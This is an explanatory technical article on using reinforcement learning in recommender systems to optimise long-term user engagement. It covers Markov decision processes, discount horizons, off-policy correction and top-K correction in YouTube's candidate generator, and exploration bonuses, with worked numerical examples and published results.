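# Reinforcement learning for long-term user value in recommender systems

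## Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

A recommender system picks, from a large collection, the few items a person sees next, such as videos on YouTube, posts on a social network or books in an online shop. Most recommenders rank items by the person's predicted immediate response, such as a click or some minutes of watching. Recommenders can also be built with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Each recommendation is then treated as one step in a long interaction, and the system can be trained to maximise a whole evening's viewing or the chance that the person comes back tomorrow or next week.

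In the early 2000s, researchers proposed treating recommendation as a sequence of decisions, and large platforms adopted the approach from about 2018. It is attractive because many effects of a recommendation appear later. A sensational video may get a click but leave the viewer annoyed enough to leave, while the first episode of a series may bring little engagement today and much more next month. But platforms can't directly observe whether their recommendations benefit users, only clicks, viewing time and return visits. Maximising these over a longer period could make a recommender more beneficial to its users, or just better at holding their attention.

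### The pipeline and the myopic ranker

A platform with millions of items cannot run its most accurate model on all of them each time someone opens the app, so it narrows them down in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) described the classic two-stage version. A fast, rough candidate generator cut YouTube's millions of videos to some hundreds that might suit the user, and a slower, more precise ranker scored those by expected watch time. The candidate generator prioritizes recall over precision (*A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models*, 2025), because the ranker can push poor items down but cannot recover good items that never reached it. Many systems add a re-ranking step that drops items the user has disliked, boosts fresh ones and spreads out similar ones, as Google's course for developers explains. The items shown to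 the user together are called the slate.

The layout has lasted. Multi-stage systems remained typical in 2025, according to *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025), with a heavier model at each step. The "For You" feed on the social network X, whose code X (2026) has published, is a current example. One source of candidates is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search across all posts: one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers match best. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then estimates the probability of 15 responses to each candidate, among them a like, a reply, a click, a follow, a block and a report. The score is a weighted sum,

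score = Σ weight × P(response),

with negative weights for responses such as blocking or reporting. After an adjustment that keeps one author from filling the feed, the system sorts by score and shows the top posts.

X's ranker is myopic in that every term in the sum is a response to the post itself. YouTube's 2016 ranker was also myopic, even though it used watch time, which measures interest better than clicks do. Engineers can account for some long-term effects when they set the weights, for instance by giving follows a large weight on the hunch that people who follow more accounts stay longer, but the formula still has no term for what the user does after this post.

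### The Markov decision process

The standard model for decisions that affect later decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the decision-maker is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. "Markov" means that nothing else about the past matters, so the state must contain every part of the history that affects what comes next.

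Designers fill in these parts quite differently. Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005), in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, built their model for Mitos, an Israeli online bookshop. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, designed theirs to recommend content such as videos and tested it on YouTube's homepage.

| Part of the MDP | Bookshop (Shani and colleagues) | Content feed (Ie and colleagues) |
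|---|---|---|
| State | The last one to three items in the shopping cart | User attributes, time of day, and a summary of past recommendations and responses |
| Action | Up to three books to recommend | A slate of items |
| Reward | Profit on the item sold | Degree of engagement, such as time spent on the item |
| Transition | The chance that the user buys each book next, with and without a recommendation | The chance of each next user state after a given slate |

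A policy gives the probability of each recommendation in each state. To compare policies, one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, is used to combine the rewards by multiplying each later one by γ once for every step of delay, so the next reward is multiplied by γ, the one after it by γ², and so on. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the horizon. The definition of a step depends on the design. Shani and colleagues counted each purchase as a step, so a purchase a minute later and one a month later had the same weight. They acknowledged that they discounted mostly for mathematical convenience.

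The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is a possible next state and P is its probability. The long-term value of showing an item is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. The equation replaces an endless sum with a relation between one step and the next. An algorithm can therefore start from rough guesses of the values and correct each one using the values of the possible next states, until they are all consistent. Shani and colleagues used policy iteration, starting from the myopic policy. This method computes the value of every state under the current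 policy, switches each state to the action that now looks best, and repeats.

If γ is 0, the second term is zero and Q equals the immediate reward. A myopic ranker is therefore a special case of a long-term one, and a platform can in principle keep its pipeline and change only the score it ranks by.

### Two items, worked through

An invented example shows how much the swap can matter. A feed has only two kinds of item. Item A gives a reward of 1, and the user then continues with probability 0.5. Item B gives 0.8, and the user continues with probability 0.9. A user who stops brings no more reward.

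Suppose the feed always shows the same kind of item, with reward r and continuation probability p. Its value satisfies the Bellman equation V = r + γpV, so V = r/(1 − γp).

| γ | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.54 | 2.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 4.21 |

A is better when only the immediate reward counts, the two tie at γ = 0.4, and at γ = 0.9 B is worth more than twice as much. If the feed otherwise always shows B and γ is 0.9, the Q-value of showing A once is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 4.21, or about 2.89. This raises the immediate reward by 0.2 but lowers the total value by about 1.3.

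The choice between A and B depends heavily on the continuation probability p, which a real system has to estimate. At γ = 0.9, B is better only if its true p is above about 0.62. A system that estimated p above this threshold when the true value was below it would wrongly choose B, and a larger γ would increase B's estimated advantage. The calculation is also the same whether people stay because B was good or because it ended on a cliffhanger.

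### Bandits, full reinforcement learning and whose data

A contextual bandit is a simpler model in which the system sees the user's state, picks an item and gets a reward, but the choice has no effect on the next state. Unlike a plain predictor, a bandit tries uncertain items to learn about them. But it optimizes only the immediate reward, so a bandit trained on the rewards above would settle on A. The survey *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (Afsar, Crump and Far, 2021) excludes bandits for this reason and reserves the term "full" reinforcement learning for problems in which actions change what comes next.

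Whether reinforcement learning is worth the added complexity depends on how much recommendations differ in their effects on later user behavior. If A and B both kept users with probability 0.9, A would be the better choice at every γ, and a bandit would identify it much more easily.

On-policy methods estimate the value of the policy that produces the data, while off-policy methods use data from one policy to evaluate or improve another. Sarsa and Q-learning both move Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus γ times a Q-value for the next state. Sarsa is on-policy and uses the Q-value of the action that the running policy chose next. Q-learning is off-policy and uses the highest Q-value of any available action, whatever the running policy chose.

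On-policy estimates can still point to a better policy. Suppose the existing feed almost always shows A. With γ at 0.9, Sarsa would estimate the value of A at about 1.82 and the value of B at about 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.82, or 2.27. B's value is higher because showing it even once keeps more people around to see A. Switching to B is one step of policy improvement. Ie and colleagues took such a step in their YouTube experiment.

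### The first systems

Shani and colleagues argued that a recommender should choose items for their consequences. For example, a site might suggest a video camera with a 0.5 chance of a sale over a video recorder with a 0.6 chance, because camera owners come back for accessories. In their data, people who bought Roger Zelazny's mythology-laden science fiction often went on to books of Greek or Hindu myth, but the reverse did not seem to hold. Bohnenberger and Jameson had already used an MDP for recommendation in 2001, to model a shopper walking through an airport, but they used hand-coded numbers and tested it on students. Shani and colleagues' system ran commercially, at Mitos, from August 2002.

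The live test split customers at random between the MDP system and a purely predictive model. Average profit per session, leaving out each session's first purchase, was 28% higher with the MDP. The evidence for this gap is weak, since chance alone would produce one as large about 8% of the time (p = 0.08, one-tailed). The gain also can't all be attributed to the longer horizon, because the MDP system weighted sales by profit and favoured books that a recommendation made more likely to sell over books that people would have bought anyway. When Shani and colleagues simulated customers with their own learned model, which favours the policy that is optimal in that model, that policy earned 118.5 shekels, against 117.0 for recommending the likeliest purchase. They concluded that the predictive model alone did very well.

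Little work followed for a decade, though Taghipour and colleagues applied Q-learning to web-page navigation in 2007. Ie and colleagues later described both this work and the bookshop system as limited to hundreds of items and a few thousand users. That understates the size of the bookshop, which had 15,000 titles and 5,000 to 6,000 visitors a day, though it was still far smaller than YouTube.

### What stood in the way of larger systems

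One obstacle is the number of items. *Recommendation as a Stochastic Sequential Decision Problem* reports that even the bookshop's model had roughly 10¹¹ possible states. Its designers handled this by ignoring purchase sequences that had never occurred and by assuming that the chance of selling one recommended book does not depend on the others beside it. With millions of videos, a table of values is infeasible, so the system has to generalise from items it has shown to items it has not. If the action is a whole slate, every combination of items is also a separate action.

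Another difficulty is that the data come from other policies. Textbook reinforcement learning begins with random actions, but a new recommender can't do that with live customers, so it has to learn from logs that an older system produced. Those logs contain many examples of the items the older system favoured and very few of anything else. Shani and colleagues had this problem when they updated their own system, so they began putting the best book in the first of their three slots and filling the other two partly at random. Larger platforms more often weight each logged choice by how much more likely the new policy is to make it than the old one was.

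The feedback is also slow and noisy. A click arrives within seconds and can be attributed to one item, but a return visit the next week follows dozens or hundreds of items and may also depend on the weather or the user's workload, so a single case can't show which item led to it. Even profit within one session was noisy in the bookshop test, where a 28% difference fell short of the usual standard of significance although the system had been running for almost a year.

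Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values or policies, eased the first of these problems enough for companies to try reinforcement learning in their products. In 2018 Gauci and colleagues described several uses at Facebook, and Chen and colleagues presented a method for learning from logs that worked in a large commercial recommender. In 2019 Ie and colleagues reported gains in engagement over a myopic system on YouTube's homepage. They framed their problem as optimising a session, and warned that very long horizons, such as a customer's lifetime, often cause problems for any reinforcement learning method.

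## How far ahead a recommender looks

In most systems, the discount factor γ sets the horizon. If every step brings a reward of 1, the discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, this total is 10, the same as ten undiscounted rewards. Later rewards still count, but less. The first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and a reward 50 steps away counts for half a percent of its undiscounted value.

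How far ahead a recommender looks with a given γ depends on what counts as a step. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at the image-sharing site Pinterest trained a video recommender with γ = 0.75 and one video per step (*RecoMind*, 2025), so it looked about four videos ahead. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues at AI VK, part of the Russian social media company VK, used γ = 0.9 for music, with one track per step (*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, 2026). They present this as a way to optimise long-term satisfaction, but their recommender looks about ten tracks ahead, which is roughly half an hour of listening.

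Steps can also differ within one system. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted to shorten the return time, the gap between sessions, on the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. Each request for more videos was a step, but the return time became known only after the session's last request. If every session had 50 requests, a discount of 0.95 per request would shrink the return time to about 8% of its value at the first request, and the next session's return time to 0.6%. Cai and colleagues therefore set the discount to 1 inside a session and applied 0.95 only at the session's end. The effective horizon is then about 20 sessions, which is five days for someone who opens the app four times a day and nearly three weeks for someone who opens it once a day.

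The value 0.95 was chosen because it did better than the others tried, not because anyone had measured how long a recommendation's effects last. In a simulator built from public short-video data, a basic version of the method had an average return time of 1.96 days with γ = 0.9, about 2% shorter than the 2.00 days with γ = 0, which counts only the next return. This comparison was made only in simulation.

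### Discounting by the clock

The bookshop system discounted a purchase equally whether it came a minute or a month after the last one. Visits to YouTube's homepage are just as unevenly spaced, so Ie and colleagues discounted by elapsed time in their live test. If consecutive visits happen at times t1 and t2, the rewards of the second are multiplied by

γ^((t2 − t1)/c),

where c sets the time scale. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1 day, a visit an hour later counts 0.996, a visit a day later 0.9, and a visit a week later 0.9⁷, or 0.48. With c = 1 hour and the same γ, the visit a week later would count for practically nothing. A published γ therefore says little about the horizon of such a system unless c comes with it.

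If a recommender discounts future reward by visit, with γ = 0.9, its effective horizon is about ten visits. That is one day for a person who visits ten times a day and ten weeks for a person who visits once a week. If it discounts by elapsed time instead, at 0.9 per day, the horizon is about ten days for both. Discounting by time also favours items that bring people back sooner, because the next visit is worth less the later it happens. A system rewarded only for engagement time therefore acquires a mild preference for frequent visits.

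Ie and colleagues also capped each user's trajectory at N days, which can matter more than the discount. With γ = 0.9, c = 1 day and a steady stream of rewards, a seven-day cap removes 48% of the total weight, while a 30-day cap removes only 4%. They give no values for N, γ or c in their account of the live test, so readers can't tell whether the system looked a few days or several weeks ahead.

### Observed sums and learned estimates

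Whatever the horizon, the system needs a way to credit later rewards to an earlier recommendation. The direct way is to wait and then add up those rewards. For an earlier YouTube system, described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) summed discounted rewards over 4 to 10 hours. Matveev and colleagues summed them to the end of an unbroken run of recommended tracks. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Pinterest that takes a discounted sum of later actions, such as saves, downloads and screenshots, up to the end of the session.

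If the policy being evaluated also produced the log, the average of many such sums is an unbiased estimate of value within the window. Each sum is noisy, though, because it includes the effects of everything the user did afterwards, such as stopping to answer the phone. If every step adds independent noise of the same size, the variance of the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ²) times the variance of one step, which is about 5 times at γ = 0.9 and 50 times at γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues give variance reduction as their reason for discounting. A low γ can therefore reflect a shortage of clean data rather than a judgement that later rewards matter less.

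The sum of rewards can be biased because it omits rewards after the window. It can also be biased when the log comes from an older policy, because that policy chose the later recommendations whose rewards are in the sum. Correcting this second bias exactly requires multiplying together an importance weight for each of those later choices, and the product can become enormous. Chen and colleagues kept only the weight of the current recommendation and accepted a slight bias. Matveev and colleagues kept up to a chosen number of weights.

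The alternative is bootstrapping, the method of Sarsa and Q-learning, which uses the model's current value estimate for the next step in place of the rewards that would follow. The system can compute a label as soon as the next step occurs, and the label includes randomness from only one step. But the label is biased whenever the model's estimate is wrong. It also changes as the model learns, which can make training unstable, so Ie and colleagues computed their labels with a second copy of the network that they updated only periodically.

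The feed from the earlier example that always shows item B illustrates the trade-off. B's reward is 0.8, users continue with probability 0.9, γ is 0.9 and the true value is 4.21. A user who leaves after one item produces a label of 0.8 under both methods. For a user who stays, the bootstrapped label is 0.8 + 0.9 × 4.21 = 4.59, whatever happens later, while the observed sum can be anything from 1.52 to almost 8. The labels average 4.21 under both methods, but their standard deviation is about 1.1 with bootstrapping and 2.2 with observed sums, so estimating the value from observed sums takes nearly four times as many users for the same precision.

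That comparison starts bootstrapping from a correct estimate. If the model wrongly puts the value at 6, the new labels average 5.66, and each round of training removes only 19% of the remaining error. Errors that training cannot remove are worse, because a small, constant overstatement in every label feeds into the next label and can grow to 1/(1 − γ) times its original size, tenfold at γ = 0.9 and a hundredfold at 0.99. So a longer horizon makes observed sums noisier and bootstrapped values more vulnerable to bias.

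Ben Ayed and colleagues used n-step returns, which add up the first n observed rewards and use a learned value to estimate the rewards after that. A larger n makes the result depend less on the model but adds more noise from real behaviour.

### The horizons of published systems

A system can also have a long horizon without a discount factor. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), also from Pinterest, describes models trained on labels for whether people revisit saved pins within fixed windows of up to seven days. The table lists it beside the reinforcement learning systems.

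| System | Horizon | How it credits later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube candidate generator, Chen and colleagues | 4–10 hours | Observed sum |
| YouTube homepage ranker, Ie and colleagues | At most N days, discounted by the clock; N, γ and c not disclosed | Bootstrapping |
| Kuaishou, return time, Cai and colleagues | About 20 sessions (γ = 0.95 per session) | Bootstrapping |
| Pinterest researchers' video ranker, Ben Ayed and colleagues | About 4 videos (γ = 0.75), within a session | Bootstrapping with n-step returns |
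| Pinterest related pins, *Save, Revisit, Retain* | Windows of 1 day and 7 days | Predicted revisits |
| VK music retrieval, offline tests only, Matveev and colleagues | About 10 tracks (γ = 0.9), within a run of recommendations | Observed sum |
| Pinterest feed, search and notifications, Wang and colleagues | To the end of the session | Observed sum, discounted |

Horizons have not grown steadily over time. The three systems that stop when a session or a run of tracks ends all date from 2025 or 2026, and Ben Ayed and colleagues left optimisation across sessions to future work. Wang and colleagues care about retention, the share of users who come back, but they stop at the session's end because return visits are sparse and late, and so hard to optimise directly. They rely on a correlation between longer sessions and earlier returns, and note that this observational evidence can't show that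 lengthening a session would bring anyone back.

### When each recommendation changes the user only slightly

Some effects that make a long horizon attractive build up over months. A team at Google AI gave two examples in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019). Changes in the quality and number of ads slowly altered how readily people clicked on them, and more diverse recommendations on YouTube slowly raised engagement. The team estimated that a policy can keep influencing a user's underlying state for 10,000 to 100,000 steps. An effective horizon of 10,000 steps requires γ = 0.9999, whereas the per-item discounts in the table give horizons of four to ten steps.

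To show why raising γ alone does not solve the problem, Mladenov and colleagues built a small model with two kinds of item. "Choc" is immediately appealing but lowers the user's satisfaction with the service, while "Kale" is less appealing but raises it. Satisfaction s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the balance of past Kale over Choc, with each item's weight falling by 10% a step. Average engagement is 8s for Choc and 2s for Kale. The recommender observes engagement but not s.

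Suppose a user has s = 0.5 and a feed that otherwise picks between the two kinds at random. By a rough calculation from these settings, showing Kale once instead of Choc immediately reduces engagement by 3 units. At γ = 0.9, higher satisfaction afterwards adds back about 2.9, so Choc is slightly better. At γ = 0.99, it adds back about 5.4, so Kale is better by 2.4. But the user's total value is then about 250, so the right choice depends on a difference of 1%.

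A learning system can easily miss a difference that small, because it has to infer satisfaction from behaviour and its summary of the user is always somewhat wrong. Mladenov and colleagues bound the resulting error in a Q-value by

ε × r_max / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest possible reward and ε measures how badly the summary predicts the user's next state. Going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 raises this bound a hundredfold, while the largest possible total value rises only tenfold. When the gap between the best two actions is less than twice the error, the system may pick the wrong one. The bound describes a worst case, but more data of the same kind does not remove this error, because the fault lies in the summary. When they added noise to the satisfaction level and trained the system ten times, the learned values of Choc and Kale were practically indistinguishable except at the highest levels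 of satisfaction.

Their remedy, advantage amplification, makes the system commit to a choice for longer. "Advantage" is the gap in value between the best action and another one. If the system must repeat each action k times, a gap that stays roughly constant from step to step grows by a factor of (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which is 4.9 for k = 5 and γ = 0.99. The larger gap is easier to distinguish from the error. However, the system can't switch when the user's state changes, which loses at most 2kL/(1 − γ) in value, where L is the most that an action's value can change from one step to the next. When users change slowly, L is small, and so is this loss.

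A more flexible version penalizes the system each time it changes its action, so that it switches only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. It can still react to a sudden event that makes one action much better, which a system that must repeat each action for a fixed period cannot do.

In simulations of the Choc and Kale model, repeating actions three or five times improved the results by a factor of almost two at γ = 0.99. The fee gave smaller gains, and too large a fee did worse than none. A real feed can't show one video five times in a row, so in a second simulation the system chose a target on a scale from Choc to Kale and presented seven items in a way that nudged the user towards it. The improvement was similar. A real platform would thus hold constant something closer to a mix of content than a single item.

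Mladenov and colleagues did not test the method live. They suspected that part of the gain came from better training data, since repeating actions also changed what the system observed while exploring. The method works only if users change as smoothly as the model assumes. The researchers acknowledge that the smooth curves behind it describe users in aggregate and can hide individuals who change much more abruptly.

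## Learning a policy from the logs of earlier policies

The logs that a recommender learns from record users' responses only to the items that earlier systems chose. YouTube's 2019 candidate generator is the best-known attempt to correct for this, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the cleanest public case of a formal reinforcement learning result inside a mature production system. Chen and colleagues trained the generator to pick videos for the homepage and for the side panel beside a playing video. It was one of many generators, and a separate ranker ordered their combined output, so the learned policy did not alone determine what users saw.

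"Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System" learns the policy directly instead of learning Q-values and picking the highest, because Q-learning can become unstable when a neural network estimates the values, while policy methods stay fairly stable if each update is small.

### From a watch history to a probability for every video

The generator summarises a user's history in a list of numbers, the state s. A recurrent neural network, a type of network that reads events one at a time, updates this state after each video a that the user watches:

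s_new = f(s, u_a).

Here u_a is a learned list of numbers that describes the video. The network also receives the page, the device and the time. Recommendations that the user ignored do not change the state, because Chen and colleagues assumed that users hardly notice them.

Each video has a second learned list of numbers, v_a, and the policy is a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities:

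π(a | s) = exp(s·v_a / T) / Σ exp(s·v_b / T).

The sum runs over every video b that the system could recommend. The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly. There are millions of videos, too many to sum over for every training example, so the system uses a random sample of them. When it serves users, a fast search finds the videos with the highest scores, and the system applies the softmax to those alone.

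REINFORCE, the training algorithm, dates from 1992. For each logged recommendation it changes the network's parameters in the direction

R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the discounted reward from that video onward, which Chen and colleagues summed over 4 to 10 hours. The second factor is the direction that makes the logged video more probable. A video that began an evening of viewing therefore gets a strong push and a video that led to two minutes of viewing gets a weak one. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, raising one lowers the others. A video that the user did not click gets no push at all, even if the user went on to watch for hours, so the system credits long-term effects only to videos that also earned an immediate reward.

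### Dividing by the old policy's probability

REINFORCE gives the right updates if the policy being trained also produced the log. Chen and colleagues simulated ten items to show what happens when an older policy produced it. Each item, numbered 1 to 10, gave a reward equal to its number. The old policy favoured the worst items, showing item 1 about 18% of the time and item 10 about 2%.

Without a correction, the new policy learns to show each item with probability proportional to the item's reward times the old policy's probability of showing it. Items 5 and 6 then get about 14% each, while the best item gets 4.5%, the same as the worst. The average reward is 5.5, better than the old policy's 4 but no better than choosing at random.

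The remedy is to multiply each update by the importance weight π/β, where π and β are the probabilities that the new policy and the behaviour policy give to the logged item. If the old policy showed a video once in a thousand recommendations and the new policy would show it once in a hundred, each logged showing counts ten times. With this weight, the simulated policy converged to always choosing item 10. This worked only because the old policy sometimes showed item 10, since no weight can recover the reward of an item that never appears in the log.

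When recommendations follow one another, an exact correction also includes the ratio of how often the two policies bring users to the current state, and the product of the weights of all later recommendations. Over 30 later recommendations, for example, this product would be about 237 if each weight were 1.2 and about 0.001 if each were 0.8. With differences this large, a few logged sequences would dominate the training.

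To justify keeping only the current weight, Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Achiam and colleagues that the resulting loss in total reward has a limit that depends on how far the two policies differ. The approximation also changes what the system learns, because R now measures the value of showing a video when the old recommenders make all the later choices. If a video is valuable only with follow-ups that the old recommenders seldom showed, R will mostly not reflect that value.

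### Estimating the behaviour policy

Computing the weight requires β, which YouTube had not recorded. The logs came from many recommenders, some of which Chen and colleagues did not control. Some recommenders were also deterministic, meaning they always showed the same videos in the same situation. Setting β to 0 or 1 for these would waste much of their data.

They therefore trained a second softmax to estimate β, the probability that the mixture of old recommenders would show each video in a given state. If one deterministic recommender always picks video A for a certain kind of user and another always picks video B, the estimate approaches how often each video appears. The second softmax shares the user state with the main policy, but its training cannot change that state. It learns from all the recommended videos, including those that users ignored, because leaving these out would bias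 β. A separate network for β used more computing and did not improve the results.

The estimate of β is least reliable for rarely shown videos, which also have the largest weights. If the true β is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0001, the weight is ten times too large. Chen and colleagues capped the weight at e³, or about 20, so a video that the new policy would choose 100 times as often as the old one counts 20 times instead of 100. The cap reduces the noise but keeps the new policy closer to the old one. The team also tried dividing each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, and penalising the policy for moving away from β, but neither improved the results further in live tests.

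### Filling a page instead of a single slot

The policy above is optimal for choosing one video, but YouTube shows a page of them at a time. In a second simulation, the system had to recommend two of ten items. One item had a reward of 10, one had 9 and the other eight had 1. With the weight π/β alone, training put almost all the probability on the best item. The second-best item got about as little as the poor ones, so the policy was no help in choosing the second recommendation.

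The top-K correction changes the question from how likely the policy is to pick a video in one draw to how likely the video is to appear on the page. Suppose the system draws K times from π and removes duplicates. A video misses every draw with probability (1 − π)^K, so it appears with probability

α = 1 − (1 − π)^K.

Chen and colleagues put α in place of π in the weighted update, which becomes (α/β) × R × ∇ log α. Since ∇ log α equals ∇α/α, the α cancels and leaves (R/β) × ∇α. By the chain rule, ∇α = K(1 − π)^(K−1) × ∇π, and ∇π equals π × ∇ log π. The update is therefore

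(π/β) × K(1 − π)^(K−1) × R × ∇ log π,

which is the earlier update with one extra multiplier. For K = 16, the value they used at YouTube, the multiplier works out as follows.

| Probability π in one draw | Probability α of appearing on the page | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 13.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.997 | 0.08 |

The top-K correction multiplies the training update for a promising video by almost 16 if the policy rarely draws it. The multiplier falls below 1 at a probability of about 0.17. A video with a probability of 0.3 is practically certain to be on the page, so training nearly stops raising it, and other good videos can gain probability. In the two-slot simulation, the correction left the second-best item with a large share. Maximizing the objective would split the probability about 53% to 47% between the best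 two items.

The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on a page, as Ie and colleagues assumed for slates, and that a video's expected return does not depend on the other videos shown. The second assumption fails for near-duplicates. Ten clips of the same football match might each have a high expected return alone, but the correction does not stop them from filling the page together.

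### Showing some videos at random

Weights can only correct for actions that the log contains, so Chen and colleagues also made the system recommend a wider range of videos. It retrieved many more videos than it needed, always kept the most probable ones and drew the rest from the others according to the softmax. Users saw less obvious videos that still had a fair chance of interesting them, whereas choosing some videos uniformly at random from YouTube's whole catalogue would inevitably have produced bad or inappropriate recommendations.

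The benefit of sampling is hard to test because it comes from better training data, and in an ordinary A/B test both groups' models learn from the same data. Chen and colleagues first checked whether sampling did any immediate harm by serving the same trained model with and without it. At T = 1, they found no significant change in watch time.

To measure the benefit of sampling recommendations, Chen and colleagues split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The first two groups got deterministic recommendations and the third got sampled ones. One model was trained on data from the first and second groups and served both. The other was trained on the same amount of data from the first and third groups and served the third. The model trained partly on sampled recommendations raised watch time by 0.07%. The gain was tiny, but only about one in nineteen of that model's training users had seen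 sampled recommendations, and Chen and colleagues expected a larger gain after a full launch.

### The live results

Chen and colleagues then tested the corrections one at a time, adding each successful change to the production system before testing the next.

| Change | Control | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight π/β | Weighting by reward only | No significant change | +0.53% |
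| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Weight π/β | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% | Not given |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | −0.35% | Not given |
| Weight cap raised from e³ to e⁵ (about 148) | Cap of e³ | −0.52% | Not given |

Weighting by π/β nearly tripled the share of the generator's proposals that came from outside the most frequently proposed videos. The correction therefore countered the tendency of popular videos to become more popular because the system already showed them. Its effect on users is harder to interpret. They watched more videos in the same total time, which Chen and colleagues took to mean that they were enjoying themselves more, but the same result would occur if users gave up on more videos early.

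With the top-K correction, users watched slightly fewer videos but spent about 1% more time on each, the opposite of the earlier pattern. This correction also has the strongest support, because going back to K = 1 in a separate five-day test undid most of the gain. K = 32 did about as well as K = 16, and a follow-up test found a further gain of 0.15% for K = 8. The worse result with the looser cap on weights fits the theory, since a few logged videos with high rewards by chance and very large weights can distort the policy.

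These gains can't be added together, because each test had a different baseline. More importantly for long-term value, the tests don't show that looking further ahead increased watch time. In every experiment, the test and control models used the same reward, summed over the same 4 to 10 hours, so the tests compare methods of learning from logs. None compares this horizon with a myopic reward. The corrections might have increased watch time just as much with a reward that covered only the next video.

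### Rewarding newly found interests

The 2019 tests used random recommendations to collect better data. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked whether helping people discover new interests benefits them directly. They modified the same REINFORCE design on an unnamed platform that serves billions of users. Its candidate generator chose from the 10 million most popular items of the previous 48 hours.

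The simplest change added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The other main change multiplied the return R by 4 when a user engaged with an item from a topic they had not touched in the past seven days. The topics were 10,000 clusters of items that people tended to consume one after another. Because this multiplier applies to the return, an unfamiliar item that the user ignores gets no extra reward.

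In offline tests, the two approaches produced equally diverse recommendations but had different side effects. Serendipity here means the average share of recommended items that came from a new topic and earned a reward.

| | Accuracy (mean average precision) | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original REINFORCE | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Entropy bonus, strength 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
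| Multiplier for new interests | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |

In live tests, the entropy bonus did not significantly improve the platform's main measure of enjoyment, and at strength 0.5 it was slightly harmful. The multiplier for new interests significantly improved the measure in a six-week test, and people came back on more days. Users in the test group engaged with more topics than those in the control group, and the difference grew from week to week. Defining novelty by the content's provider instead of its topic had a neutral result.

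They then added an input marking which past items had been such discoveries, which the network could use to adjust the user state. Compared with the multiplier alone, users returned on more days, and more casual users, who were active on one to four days out of 14, became regular "core" users.

The experiments were randomised, so they are good evidence that these changes increased use of the platform. The evidence that serendipity caused the increase is weaker, because it comes from comparing a few variants that also differed in accuracy and other ways. The researchers also treat the move from casual to core use as a sign of a better long-term experience, which it may or may not be. As in 2019, they did not vary the horizon. The system gave new interests more weight because the designers multiplied their reward, not because it had learned that new interests bring benefits weeks later.

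Ordinary experiments may also miss part of the value of exploration, because once exploration has found an audience for an obscure video, other recommenders can show it to everyone, including the control group. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su and colleagues (2023) report that exploration often has neutral or even negative effects on engagement in such experiments. They propose measuring how exploration enlarges the pool of content and how a larger pool affects users over time.

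*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and YouTube, uses one large language model to propose interests that are new to a user and another to rank the proposals by users' collective feedback. It uses two models because a single model has trouble making proposals that are both novel and relevant. The 2021 system relied on one policy, and the strength of the bonus set the balance between novelty and relevance.

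### Critics and unfamiliar items

The YouTube generator calculates R from logged outcomes under the old recommenders. An actor-critic method replaces R with the output of a critic, a second model that estimates an item's long-term value. A critic that learns by bootstrapping with the new policy's choices can estimate this value assuming the new policy also makes the later recommendations. Chen, Xu and colleagues brought this family of methods to recommendation in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2022).

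A critic trained on logged data also assigns values to items that the old recommenders almost never showed in the user's situation, and nothing in the log corrects its errors on those items. A policy that chooses the item with the highest estimated value therefore tends to choose overestimated ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 rarely shown items are each worth 1 and that the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate will be about 2.6 on average, so the policy will usually prefer that item to a frequently shown one that is really worth 2. Bootstrapping then passes the inflated value on to earlier states. A live system would soon reveal the error because users would ignore the item, but offline learning uses only a fixed log, so the error remains.

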